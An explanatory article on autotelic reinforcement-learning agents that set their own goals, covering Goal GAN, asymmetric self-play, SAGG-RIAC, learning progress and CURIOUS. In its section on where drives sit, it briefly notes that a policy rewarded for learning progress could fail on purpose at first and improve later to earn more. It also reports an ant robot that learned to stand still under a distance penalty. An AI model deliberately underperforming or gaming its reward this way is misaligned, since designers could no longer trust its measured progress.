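# Autotelic agents that invent their own goals under a fixed intrinsic drive

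## What an autotelic agent is and what its designer fixes

An autotelic agent is a learning system that generates its own goals and its own signals of success. Without being given a list of tasks, it might set itself the goal of moving a block to a certain spot, try to get it there, check whether the block arrived, and go on to another goal. Its designer fixes the agent's drive in advance. The drive is the rule for what makes a goal worth generating or choosing, for instance that the outcome is new or that practice on the goal is producing improvement. Researchers have built such agents for simulated mazes and physical robots, and more recently out of large language models. How much the designer fixes differs a good deal from one system to the next.

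### Goals in reinforcement learning

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment (where the robot's arm is, where the blocks are), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a constant no greater than 1.

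In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer writes one reward function for one task. The agent receives rewards for its steps but has no access to the function itself. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy the current goal as a second input and makes the reward depend on that goal, so one network can learn to push a block left for one goal and right for another. The idea of training one agent for many goals goes back to Kaelbling in 1993. In 2015, Schaul and others showed that a single neural network of this kind could generalise to new goals.

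*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first element, $z_g$, is a compact description of the outcome, which may be a set of coordinates, an image compressed into a short list of numbers, or a sentence. The second, $R_g$, is the success test, which the survey calls the goal-achievement function. It measures how far events have met the description. If the goal is to move a block to a target position, the test can be a distance check that returns 1 when the block is within some tolerance of the target and 0 otherwise. A simple distance check doesn't work for a sentence such as "grow any blue object", so the test is a classifier that outputs yes or no. The goal space is the set of all goals that a system can express.

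Colas and colleagues started from a definition by the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, in which a goal is a representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. The pair captures the representation. The agent is committed to the goal only in that its policy takes $z_g$ as an input and acts differently because of it. This commitment is weaker than a human's, but it is enough to distinguish an agent that has goals from one that only collects reward.

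### Knowledge and competence

People do some things for the satisfaction of doing them. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students with the same mathematics homework. One finds it interesting, which is intrinsic motivation, while the other wants a good grade, which is extrinsic. Engineers have imitated intrinsic motivation with rewards that a program computes from its own learning. Colas and colleagues, following a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan, sort these rewards into two families.

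Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for surprise, novelty or a gain in information, which the program measures by comparing what the agent observes with what it predicted. A robot with this motivation tends to move towards the parts of a room where its predictions fail, but it never represents an outcome it is trying to bring about. Engineers often add such a reward to an ordinary task in which success is rare, because it keeps the agent exploring.

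Competence-based motivation concerns control and rewards an agent for reaching goals it has set itself. To earn this reward, the agent has to represent goals, select them and test whether it has reached them. Colas and colleagues therefore reserve the word "autotelic" for agents with competence-based motivation, which excludes robots that have only knowledge-based curiosity, however strong.

Learning progress can serve as a reward in either family. Early work rewarded a machine for getting better at predicting. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presented one such system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. In 2007 Oudeyer and Kaplan also suggested rewarding progress in competence, meaning a rise in the agent's chance of reaching a goal. The calculation is nearly the same, but only the competence version requires goals.

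### Where the word and the method come from

The word "autotelic" predates autotelic agents. In the 1970s, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others who put great effort into difficult activities, often without gaining pay or status. He called these activities autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), and he called the absorbed enjoyment that tends to accompany them flow. In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels recounts the theory that flow depends on a match between challenge and skill. Too much challenge for a person's skill produces anxiety, and too little produces boredom. Skill grows with practice, so the match never lasts, and a climber has to look for harder climbs to restore it.

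Steels, who then directed Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, had been turning this theory into a design for robots since 2004. He objected that existing agents had no overall motivation of their own and that designers steered their development through carefully prepared data and reward functions. His autotelic agents continually estimate their skill and the difficulty of their current task, and they raise or lower the difficulty to keep the two in balance. He found that the agents also needed to "shake up" their challenge levels occasionally, or they settled into a comfortable state well below what they could have reached.

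The method also descends from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces this line to Weng and others, who argued around 2000 that a robot should develop under an internal programme written before anyone knows which tasks it will meet. In 2004, Barto and others gave such a programme a drive by bringing intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning. Their agent created a new reusable skill whenever it came upon a striking event. Santucci and others later used self-generated goals to let a robot order its own training. The survey by Colas and colleagues joined this tradition to deep neural networks and called the resulting agents autotelic, an older term from psychology.

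The word "autotelic" changed meaning when it moved from psychology to AI. Csikszentmihalyi applied it to activities that people pursue for their own sake, even if someone else thought of them. For example, a climber can be in flow on a route that somebody else laid out. Colas and colleagues apply it to agents that generate their own goals, and their definition does not require the agent to pursue any particular goal for its own sake.

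### The common loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. The agent generates candidate goals, chooses one, attempts it, judges the attempt and updates itself with the result. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a robot simple enough to show every step. It has wheels, and it drives around a walled arena with a ball that it can push. In the plainest version a goal is a displacement of the ball, so that (1, 0) stands for one unit to the right. If the ball in fact moves by $d$, the success test returns

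$$R_g = e^{-\lVert g - d \rVert^2},$$

which equals 1 for an exact hit and falls towards 0 as the ball ends up further from the target.

Suppose the robot chooses the goal (1, 0) but catches the ball on the wrong side and sends it one unit to the left. The outcome is (−1, 0), the squared distance from the goal is 4, and the test returns about 0.02. The attempt almost completely failed to reach (1, 0), but the same movement is a perfect push to the left. The robot can therefore store it under the goal (−1, 0), for which the test returns 1, and train on it as a success. This is hindsight relabelling, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt as if the outcome it reached had been the goal. It works because the agent has the success test itself and can apply it to any stored attempt and any goal without moving again. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot do this because it has no access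 to its reward function. According to Colas and colleagues, the technique dramatically increases how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience.

The last step also updates the choice of goals. Suppose the designer has made learning progress the drive, and count an attempt as a success when the ball stops close enough to its target. Short pushes succeed ten times out of ten, and did so before. Longer pushes succeeded twice in the previous ten attempts and six times in the latest ten. A third kind of goal asks for a displacement of (100, 100) in an arena ten units wide, and it has never succeeded and never will. Competence is highest on the short pushes, but only the longer ones show any progress, from 0.2 to 0.6, so the robot practises those. Once it has mastered them, progress there falls to zero and its practice moves elsewhere. The result is a curriculum, an order of goals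 from easier to harder, that nobody wrote down. (How best to measure progress is a technical matter of its own.)

Forestier and colleagues also built a physical version. A robot arm faces two joysticks, one of which steers a second robot that can hit a ball. Other objects nearby are ones the arm cannot affect. The arm starts with no information about which objects it can control or which ones it can use as tools to move others. The system learned on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer.

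### What the designer fixes

The ball robot's designer has fixed nearly everything. The designer defined the goal space by hand, so the robot can aim at any displacement of the ball but cannot form the goal of spinning in circles or of leaving the ball alone. The designer also wrote the success test, made learning progress the drive, and set a selection rule that turns the drive into choices. Forestier and colleagues suggest using a bandit algorithm for this rule, which tries several options and shifts towards those that have recently given the best return. The drive and the selection rule can vary separately. Two robots with the same drive will behave differently if one always practises the goal with the most progress while the other picks a random goal every fifth time.

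Colas and colleagues classify 27 real systems by how much of this they learn for themselves. In 12, the designers fixed both the goal descriptions and the success tests, so the system only chooses among goals. Another 9 learn their goal descriptions, typically by compressing images of states they have visited, but use a fixed success test. Only 6 learn both, including IMAGINE, whose goals are sentences. In all 27, the designers set the criterion for choosing goals, even where a learned component makes the choice.

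Even a system that learns its goal descriptions can only aim at outcomes that resemble states it has already seen if it builds its goal space from those states. Colas and colleagues regard this as a drastic limit on discovery.

Colas and colleagues use "autotelic" broadly, for any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, whatever else the designer has fixed. Whether a system qualifies can then depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. In one of their examples, Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, picks at the start of each episode how heavily to weigh the game's score against a reward for exploration. Its makers described this as a technique for adjusting the reward and did not speak of goals. Colas and colleagues treat the weight as a goal and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, so they conclude that Agent57 is autotelic. This redescribes the system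 without changing its code, and it should take more than that for goals to count as an agent's own.

### Three places for a drive

In some systems, the drive is a reward that trains the goal generator. Sukhbaatar and others (2018) and Campero and others (2021) used two learners, one that proposes goals and one that tries to reach them. The proposer earns reward for goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. For the ball robot, a second network would learn which displacements are difficult but achievable. Over many rounds, the reward shapes which goals the proposer generates, and these may include goals that the designer never thought of.

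A drive can also be a rule for sampling goals, as in the ball robot. The program keeps a tally for each region of the goal space and uses these tallies to sample goals, so no network has to learn what the designer values. Other systems of this type estimate which outcomes the agent has seldom reached and sample those more often.

With language models, the drive can be a sentence in a prompt. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island, with no task and no reward. In their main experiments, a text file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The agents stacked blocks, climbed hills and staged games of bowling. They carried what they learned from hour to hour in written notes, since the underlying model's weights did not change. Cloos and colleagues distinguish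 their agents from earlier autotelic systems, in which an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. The distinction is fair, but the file still works much like a drive, because it is fixed, written by the designers and favours some activities over others. It is much looser than a formula, since nothing computes whether the agent has been curious enough, and what "curious" means in practice depends on the model's earlier training.

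Wherever the drive is located in the system, the part that acts is usually rewarded for something other than satisfying it. Forestier and colleagues use two separate rewards. The reward for the current goal measures how well the ball's movement matched the target. The intrinsic reward measures how useful it was to choose that goal, and it updates only the choice of goals. The policy that drives the wheels therefore learns to put the ball where the goal specifies and receives no reward for learning progress.

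This division is useful because a policy rewarded for learning progress could earn more by failing on purpose at first and improving afterwards. It is still a design choice, and some systems do without it. Steels's agents choose each action partly by how it affects the balance of challenge and skill, so they can choose a less useful action if it improves that balance. In DIAYN, a system from 2019, a second network tries to guess from the agent's behaviour which skill it is practising, and the policy is rewarded for making the guess easy. The designers wanted distinct behaviour, which is also the test of success, so the drive and the success test are the same.

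The question "Why did the robot push the ball to the right?" therefore usually has two correct answers. One is that pushing the ball to the right was the current goal, and training had rewarded the policy for reaching its goals. The other is that the robot had this goal because practicing it was producing progress, which a designer had made the criterion for selecting goals. The first answer makes the push look like something done for its own sake, while the second makes it look like an exercise that the robot will drop when practice stops producing progress.

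Humans, like machines, have drives they did not choose. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective* reports the view that evolution gave us curiosity, which brings no immediate survival advantage but leads to skills that do. Children don't choose to be curious, yet few people would conclude that their games therefore belong to natural selection. But an engineer, unlike natural selection, has purposes and can rewrite the drive at any time. Are the goals an autotelic agent invents its own, or are they means of satisfying a drive it did not choose?

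## Goal GAN and goals of intermediate difficulty

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, that learned to walk to any point in a maze on command. The ant starts with an untrained policy and rarely gets far. If the program picks targets at random from the whole floor, almost every attempt fails and earns zero reward, so the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. If it picks only targets next to the starting position, the ant soon has nothing left to learn. The paper's system, Goal GAN, generates targets between these extremes. Its drive is a rule that favours goals of intermediate difficulty, meaning those where the agent's success rate is neither close to zero nor close to 100%.

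A goal in this system is a region of the state space. The ant's state is a list of 41 numbers, which include the angles and speeds of its joints. A function $f$, which the designers wrote, reduces the list to the two coordinates of the robot's centre of mass. For a target $g$, the region is

$$S^g = \{s : d(f(s), g) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, half a metre for the ant. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it enters the region, which also ends the attempt, and 0 until then. Its expected return on a goal is therefore its competence, the probability $R^g(\pi)$ that the policy $\pi$ reaches the region within the time limit of 500 steps.

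The designers wanted high coverage, which is average competence over all goals:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_g}\left[R^g(\pi)\right].$$

Here $p_g$ is the test distribution, which sets how much each goal counts. Florensa and colleagues made it uniform, so a far corner of the maze counts as much as a point near the start.

### Labelling goals by success rate

Training runs in rounds. After each round, the program looks at the goals it has just used and labels them by how often the robot reached them. A goal gets the label 1 if it belongs to the set

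$$\text{GOID}_i = \{g : R_{\min} \le R^g(\pi_i) \le R_{\max}\},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy in round $i$. Otherwise it gets 0. Florensa and colleagues set the bounds at 0.1 and 0.9. The lower bound excludes goals that produce too little reward to learn from. Without the upper bound, the robot could spend its training on a few targets it has already mastered.

Suppose the robot has tried four targets ten times each. It never reached A, reached B three times and C seven times, and reached D every time. The success rates are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so B and C get the label 1 while A and D get 0. The rule treats B and C the same, although C is much easier. It also gives A, which is too hard, the same label as D, which is too easy. Target A might be a point that the robot will reach after more training or a point inside a wall, and its label would be 0 in either case.

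In the actual experiments, the program estimated the success rate of most goals from at most four attempts. With four attempts the only possible rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so any lower bound between 0 and 0.25 gives the same labels, and so does any upper bound between 0.75 and 1. Florensa and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of bounds. It also means that, with bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, the program simply kept any goal that the robot had both reached and missed at least once. The program would wrongly discard a goal with a true success rate of 0.1 about 66% of the time, because the robot would fail all four attempts. Learning seems to tolerate such errors, since the robot learned only slightly faster when the researchers used three fresh attempts to label each goal.

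### Generating new goals

The labels only cover targets that the robot has already tried. To produce new ones, Florensa and colleagues adapted the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks best known for producing images. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, in this case a target. The discriminator $D$ gives each target a score. An ordinary GAN learns only from examples it should imitate, but this one also learns from examples it should avoid. The discriminator minimises

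$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[y_g (D(g)-1)^2 + (1-y_g)(D(g)+1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[(D(G(z))+1)^2\right],$$

and the generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[D(G(z))^2\right].$$

The distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ covers the goals of the previous round, $p_z$ is the distribution of the random numbers, and $y_g$ is a goal's label. The first term of the discriminator's loss applies only to goals labelled 1 and moves their scores towards 1. The second applies to goals labelled 0, the negative examples, and moves their scores towards −1. The third moves the scores of generated goals towards −1. The generator's loss is smallest when its goals score 0.

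Training lowers the scores of all generated targets, including good ones, but raises the scores of good goals from the last round. Suppose that around some point, these good goals occur with density $p$ and generated targets with density $q$, and there are no negative examples nearby. The score that minimises $p(D-1)^2 + q(D+1)^2$ is $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which is 0 when $p=q$. In the ideal case, the generator therefore does best by producing good targets in the same proportions as they occur in the data. If it kept producing a single good target, $q$ would exceed $p$ there and the score would drop below 0. Negative examples lower the scores around targets that the robot has mastered or can't yet reach. They are useful because good goals are scarce, and a generator trained on only a few positive examples would be less accurate.

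The program then adds random noise to every generated target, so some targets fall beyond the places where the robot has succeeded. Two thirds of the goals in each round come from the generator. The rest come from a store of earlier goals, which the robot keeps practising so that it doesn't forget how to reach them. The program stores a goal only if it lies further than $\epsilon$ from every goal already stored, which keeps out near-copies. The policy trains on this mixture by ordinary reinforcement learning, the program labels the results, and the next round begins.

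An untrained generator would produce mostly impossible targets, and every label would be 0. Florensa and colleagues therefore let the untrained robot move around first, then trained the generator to reproduce the positions it visited. The targets spread from there, and on an open floor they form a ring around the starting point that widens as the robot learns to walk further.

### The experiments with the ant

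The researchers tested the ant on an open floor ten metres square and in a U-shaped maze, with ten runs of each method. Goal GAN raised coverage faster than every baseline in both settings. Uniform sampling, which draws targets evenly from the whole goal space, did very poorly because it spent most attempts on targets the ant could not reach. The researchers also tried guiding the ant with a penalty proportional to its distance from the target, but it learned to stand still.

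Two baselines set goals in more elaborate ways. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and stops. In one version the environment then resets, and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, Bob has to undo what Alice did. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

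$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant here, not a discount. Bob's reward favours speed, while Alice's favours tasks that take Bob longer than they took her. If Bob runs out of time, the program sets $t_B$ to the time that was left when Alice stopped. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice earns $60\gamma$ for a ten-step task that Bob fails, but only $20\gamma$ for a thirty-step task that he fails. The best task for her is the shortest one that is still beyond him.

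This reward encodes nearly the same preference as Goal GAN's rule without measuring a success rate. In the version with a reset, every target is also reachable, because Alice has just been there. However, the environment must be reversible or resettable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, deterministic worlds, once neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed, Bob must know the quickest route between any two states. Otherwise, Alice could earn reward by setting a route on which he was slow. Training may not reach that point, though. Held and others had argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this analysis assumed a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which they considered unlikely in practice.

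On the ant, self-play did better than uniform sampling but worse than Goal GAN. The plot makes self-play look better than it was, because it leaves out the attempts needed to train Alice, which are as many as Bob's. However, Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed self-play to help Bob learn one target task faster, not to cover a whole goal space.

The other baseline was SAGG-RIAC, from Baranes and Oudeyer's *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). It descends from Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity but explores outcomes instead of movements. A robot that varies its goals learns to push a ball in ten directions, when varying its movements might have taught it ten ways to push the ball forward. SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space into regions and uses learning progress to choose among them. On the ant, it increasingly favoured areas it had already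 divided finely, which slowed its expansion into new ones.

SAGG-RIAC probably lost to Goal GAN in the main comparison because of the way it divides the goal space, rather than because learning progress is a worse drive than intermediate difficulty. In another experiment, Florensa and colleagues replaced Goal GAN's intermediate-difficulty label with one based on learning progress and kept the rest of the method. The ant learned at a very similar rate, although measuring progress took more attempts. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, likewise places Goal GAN among methods that use intermediate difficulty as an approximation to learning progress.

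### How much the rule contributes

Only about 20% of the generated goals were of intermediate difficulty, and this share stayed roughly constant as the robot improved, yet the curriculum worked. Two variants help to explain why. In the first, the researchers ignored the labels and trained the GAN on every goal from the previous round. The added noise still spread the goals outwards, but at a pace unrelated to what the robot could do, and the robot learned more slowly than it did with the labels.

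The second variant was an oracle, which shows how well the rule could work with perfect information. It drew targets evenly from the reachable area, tested the robot on each one and kept only those within the bounds. This took orders of magnitude more attempts than Goal GAN. The ant learned nearly as fast with Goal GAN as with the oracle, so a more accurate generator would have helped little on these tasks.

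A further experiment tested whether the generator could follow several frontiers at once, using a simple moving point instead of the ant and a maze with many branching paths. Coverage was 0.014 after the first round, 0.53 after 10, 0.78 after 30 and 0.98 after 100. At intermediate stages, the generated targets clustered at the ends of several paths at the same time, although the researchers had not specified the number of clusters in advance.

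In the last experiment, most of the goal space was out of reach. The point could move within a narrow strip, and the researchers added dimensions in which it could hardly move. With six dimensions, the point could reach only about 0.02% of the space. Uniform sampling performed worse as the dimensions increased, while Goal GAN's performance fell much less because it kept its targets near the strip. The distance-based reward that had failed with the ant reached perfect coverage here, since the best policy was to go straight to the target, which made a curriculum less necessary.

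### What the system invented and what it received

Goal GAN generated the targets and indirectly determined their order, so no engineer listed points in the maze or decided that the near side of the U should come before the far side. The system also learned which points were reachable.

The designers decided that goals would be positions, so the ant could not aim to face a certain way or to stop at its destination, and running through the goal region counted as success. They also fixed the tolerance, the bounds, the test distribution and the coverage objective. Florensa and colleagues say that their method needs no prior knowledge of the environment. It does not need the maze's layout, but the $x$ and $y$ coordinates and the distance test already give it a good deal of information about what matters in a maze. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods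 that build curricula, classifies the criterion for a mastered task as expert knowledge and lists Goal GAN among the methods that require it.

Florensa and colleagues justify the rule of intermediate difficulty only as an efficient way to increase coverage, so the drive is a means to an end that they chose. As with the ball robot, the policy earns reward only for reaching its current goal.

The method also assumes that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably. The researchers call this assumption reasonable for any practical robotics problem. The method depends on it because the program keeps training on a goal until the robot reaches it consistently. A goal whose outcome stayed random would keep the label 1 forever, which is one reason other designers prefer learning progress.

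### Later goal generators

Much of the later work kept the rule and replaced the GAN. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes Goal GAN for needing carefully chosen first goals and for the instability of GAN training. There is also evidence that the GAN was not essential. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues let the ant move at random for a while after it reached a goal and used the positions it visited as candidate goals. These candidates were certain to be reachable and tended to be near the limit of the robot's ability. With the same bounds on difficulty, coverage rose about as fast as with Goal GAN.

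Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also replaced Goal GAN's hand-written distance with a learned estimate of how many actions separate two states. Performance stayed comparable, but the learned success test became more lenient as the robot improved. The robot needed fewer actions to cover the same ground, so more positions fell within the fixed threshold around the target. Training the estimate on random movements, whose speed doesn't change, largely prevented this.

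Other researchers changed how the program estimates difficulty. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, trained a separate network, the judge, to predict the probability that the agent would reach a goal. Their generator takes a desired probability as an input and produces goals at every level of difficulty. It also takes an observation of the current environment, so it can handle rooms in which the achievable goals change between episodes. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, trained several networks to predict the agent's return on a goal and selected goals on which the predictions differed. The predictions tend to agree when a goal is clearly easy or hopeless, so disagreement indicates a goal of intermediate difficulty.

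*Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) represents the curriculum as 100 candidate goals that move through the goal space. A learned predictor of success attracts them to areas of intermediate difficulty, a second model keeps them within the area that seems reachable, and a repelling force stops them from bunching together. Once the agent has mastered everything, the candidates spread out evenly, so some will land in any sizeable area where the agent has lost its skill. When the researchers added walls to a maze during training, their agent recovered its earlier coverage, while Goal GAN's coverage stayed below its previous peak. Goal GAN was also the weakest overall of the published methods they compared against, which they attribute to unstable training and unreachable goals. The new method's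 advantage was clearest in spaces broken up by obstacles, but in a U-shaped ant maze like the one Florensa and colleagues had used, it did about as well as its competitors.

The rule is still in use, and researchers have extended it to language models that set their own problems. In robotics, *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) applies it to robots that bend flexible objects into a required shape. The program tries each candidate shape in a learned model of the world, and the robot practises only on those where the predicted error is slightly too large to count as success.

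*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses the same bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 but measures difficulty after the agent has had time to explore and adapt to a goal. The agent gets several episodes, and only its success in the final ones counts. A goal that it fails at first but soon learns to reach is therefore not classed as too hard. In small grid worlds with several rooms, the trained agent reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals within 20 episodes as an agent pre-trained with DIAYN. It still failed the hardest tasks, and in two of the three benchmarks it received no reward on 60% of tasks.

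Pappalardo still had to decide what would count as a goal, and he tried two definitions. One specifies how many objects of each kind the grid should contain, and the other specifies the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. The drive was the same in both cases, but on a test that required unlocking a door, the agent trained on object counts achieved an average return of 0.75 and the agent trained on exact layouts 0.02.

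## Learning progress in CURIOUS and MAGELLAN

An agent that reaches a goal half the time may be about to master it, or the outcome may depend on luck. The success rate alone cannot separate these cases, so many designers use learning progress, which measures whether the success rate is changing. Let $r_j$ be 1 if the agent's $j$-th attempt at a goal succeeded and 0 if it failed. After $n$ attempts, the program estimates competence from the latest $l$ of them, and learning progress from the difference between this window and the one before it:

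$$C(n) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} r_{n-j}, \qquad LP(n) = C(n) - C(n-l).$$

This formula measures past progress, but the designer cares about future progress. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines learning progress as the rise in competence that further practice on a goal would bring. An agent can't measure that without doing the practice, so most systems assume that recent progress will continue. The assumption fails for a goal that the agent could soon learn but has never reached. Measured progress on such a goal is zero, the same as for an impossible goal, and the agent will discover the difference only if it sometimes practises goals that show no progress.

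Many systems use the absolute value of learning progress, $|LP|$. If competence on a goal falls from 0.9 to 0.5, learning progress is −0.4, and an agent that favors large positive values would avoid the goal just when it is losing the skill. With the absolute value, the agent practices that goal as much as one whose competence has risen by 0.4. Baranes and Oudeyer used the absolute value in SAGG-RIAC for this reason. A robot with a broken part should retry the goals it used to reach and find out whether it can reach them again.

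### A coin flip among four goals

Forestier and colleagues illustrate the advantage of learning progress with an agent that tries to predict the roll of a die, which it cannot get better at with practice. In the table below, an agent has four goals and has attempted each one ten times in each window. The last goal replaces the die with a coin flip to simplify the arithmetic, so the agent succeeds half the time whatever it does.

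| Goal | Successes in the previous 10 attempts | Successes in the latest 10 attempts | Rule of intermediate difficulty (0.1 to 0.9) | Absolute learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 10 | 10 | Drop | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | Drop | 0 |
| Improving | 3 | 6 | Keep | 0.3 |
| Coin flip | 5 | 5 | Keep | 0 |

Goal GAN's rule keeps both the improving goal and the coin flip, and once the agent masters the improving goal, only the coin flip is left. Selecting goals by learning progress excludes the coin flip from the start because its success rate doesn't change.

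The table makes learning progress look better than it is, though, because it gives the coin flip exactly five successes in each window. With a fair coin, two windows of ten contain the same number of successes only about 18% of the time. The average absolute difference between their success rates is also about 0.18, which is more than half the real progress on the improving goal. Mastered and impossible goals produce no such error, since every attempt at them ends the same way. Random error is largest at a success rate of one half, so the coin flip shows more false progress than any other goal. Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because chance rises and falls both count as progress instead of canceling out over time.

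Longer windows reduce the error. With 300 attempts in each window, the coin flip's average false progress falls to about 0.03. But old results then stay in the estimate longer, so the agent keeps practising goals it has already mastered and is slow to notice that others have become learnable.

### From regions of a space to objects on a table

A robot whose goals are positions in space will rarely attempt exactly the same one twice, so Baranes and Oudeyer measured progress over regions of the goal space. SAGG-RIAC starts with one region that covers the whole space. When a region has collected a set number of attempts, the program tries several random cuts and keeps the one that best separates areas of high and low progress. Competence is the negative squared distance between the target and the point the robot reached, so a near miss scores higher than a wide one, and anything within the tolerance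 scores the maximum of 0.

The program typically chooses 70% of its goals by picking a region with probability proportional to the progress made there, then picking a random goal inside it. Another 20% are random goals from the whole space. For the remaining 10%, it again picks a region by progress but chooses a goal near the one where the robot has done worst.

Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on an arm with many joints, a four-legged robot and an arm holding a flexible fishing rod. The four-legged robot's movements had 24 adjustable parameters, while its goals specified only its final position and orientation. Choosing goals by progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random, and the robots also learned which parts of their goal spaces they could reach.

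Forestier and colleagues gave their robot arm with two joysticks a separate goal space for each object, so no program had to work out how to divide the goals. Seven of the 15 spaces were for things the arm could affect, directly or through a tool: its own hand, the two joysticks, a second robot, a ball, and a light and a sound that the ball could set off. The other eight were for distractors, two that moved at random and six that stayed still. A goal was a path for one object to follow over five seconds. To estimate progress, the program found the most similar goal it had tried before and compared how close each attempt had come to its goal. It used signed progress here, so an object whose average progress was zero or negative could be chosen only in the 20% of choices that were random.

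The robot moved from easier objects to harder ones, as intended, but a version that picked objects at random explored about as well. Both versions did much better than the alternatives, and only they discovered the light and the sound. A robot that set itself goals only for the ball did no better than one that moved at random, because it had not learned to reach the joysticks.

Variety helped so much because the arm sometimes moved one object by accident while aiming at another. When it aimed at the left joystick, it moved the right one in about 5% of attempts, while random movements almost never did. When it aimed at the right joystick, it moved the second robot about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence for setting goals about many objects than for selecting those goals by learning progress. However, Forestier and colleagues ran each of these methods only three times,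 so they could have missed a moderate difference between them. In the 2022 journal version, they added a simulated two-dimensional world and a Minecraft environment. They found that exploration guided by learning progress was about as efficient as exploration guided by a curriculum designed by hand with knowledge of the task.

### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

The joystick robot learned by storing its past movements and reusing the one that had come closest to the current goal. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) replaced this memory with a single neural network that serves as the policy for every goal. They tested it on a simulated robot arm in front of a table with two cubes. The agent moves the gripper in three dimensions and controls how far it opens.

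The goals belong to modules. A module is a goal space together with its success test, such as "put the cube at position $x$" for any $x$ on the table. The main experiments use four of them:

- Reach: move the gripper to a point in space.
- Push: move the first cube to a point on the table.
- Pick and Place: move the first cube to a point in space.
- Stack: put the first cube on top of the second.

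For the first three, the test checks whether the gripper or cube is within 0.05 units of its target. Stack also requires the gripper to be some distance from the cube, since otherwise the robot could pass by holding the cube in place.

The network receives the state of the world, the current goal and a marker for the active module. The goal is a list of numbers with a slot for each module, and every slot except the active one contains zeros. Filling all the slots would require the agent to achieve a goal in every module at once, which is sometimes impossible, and an agent trained on such goals never succeeded at anything. Colas and colleagues also trained a separate network for each module, which worked but took about 450,000 episodes to learn what the shared network learned in about 250,000.

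The agent tests itself in one episode out of ten. It picks a module at random and acts without the random noise that it otherwise adds for exploration, and only these results enter its estimate of competence. The window is 300 tests long. With four modules, each gets a test about once in forty episodes, so a full window spans roughly 12,000 episodes. The program then chooses module $M_i$ for ordinary practice with probability

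$$p(M_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|},$$

where $N$ is the number of modules and $\epsilon$, set to 0.4, is the share of choices made at random. If the four modules show absolute progress of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. Within the chosen module, the program draws a goal uniformly at random.

Because the formula divides by the total, only relative progress matters, so learning progress keeps an agent away from a module with random outcomes only while there is something else to learn. If the agent has mastered three modules and success on the fourth is a coin flip, the fourth module's false progress of about 0.03 is the only progress in the sum, and that module gets 70% of the practice.

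The same probabilities determine which experience the network trains on. A module with high progress therefore gets a larger share of the training as well as more attempts. Hindsight relabelling works across modules, so an episode in which the robot was trying to reach a point can be used to train Push if the cube happened to move.

### Distractors, forgetting and a faulty sensor

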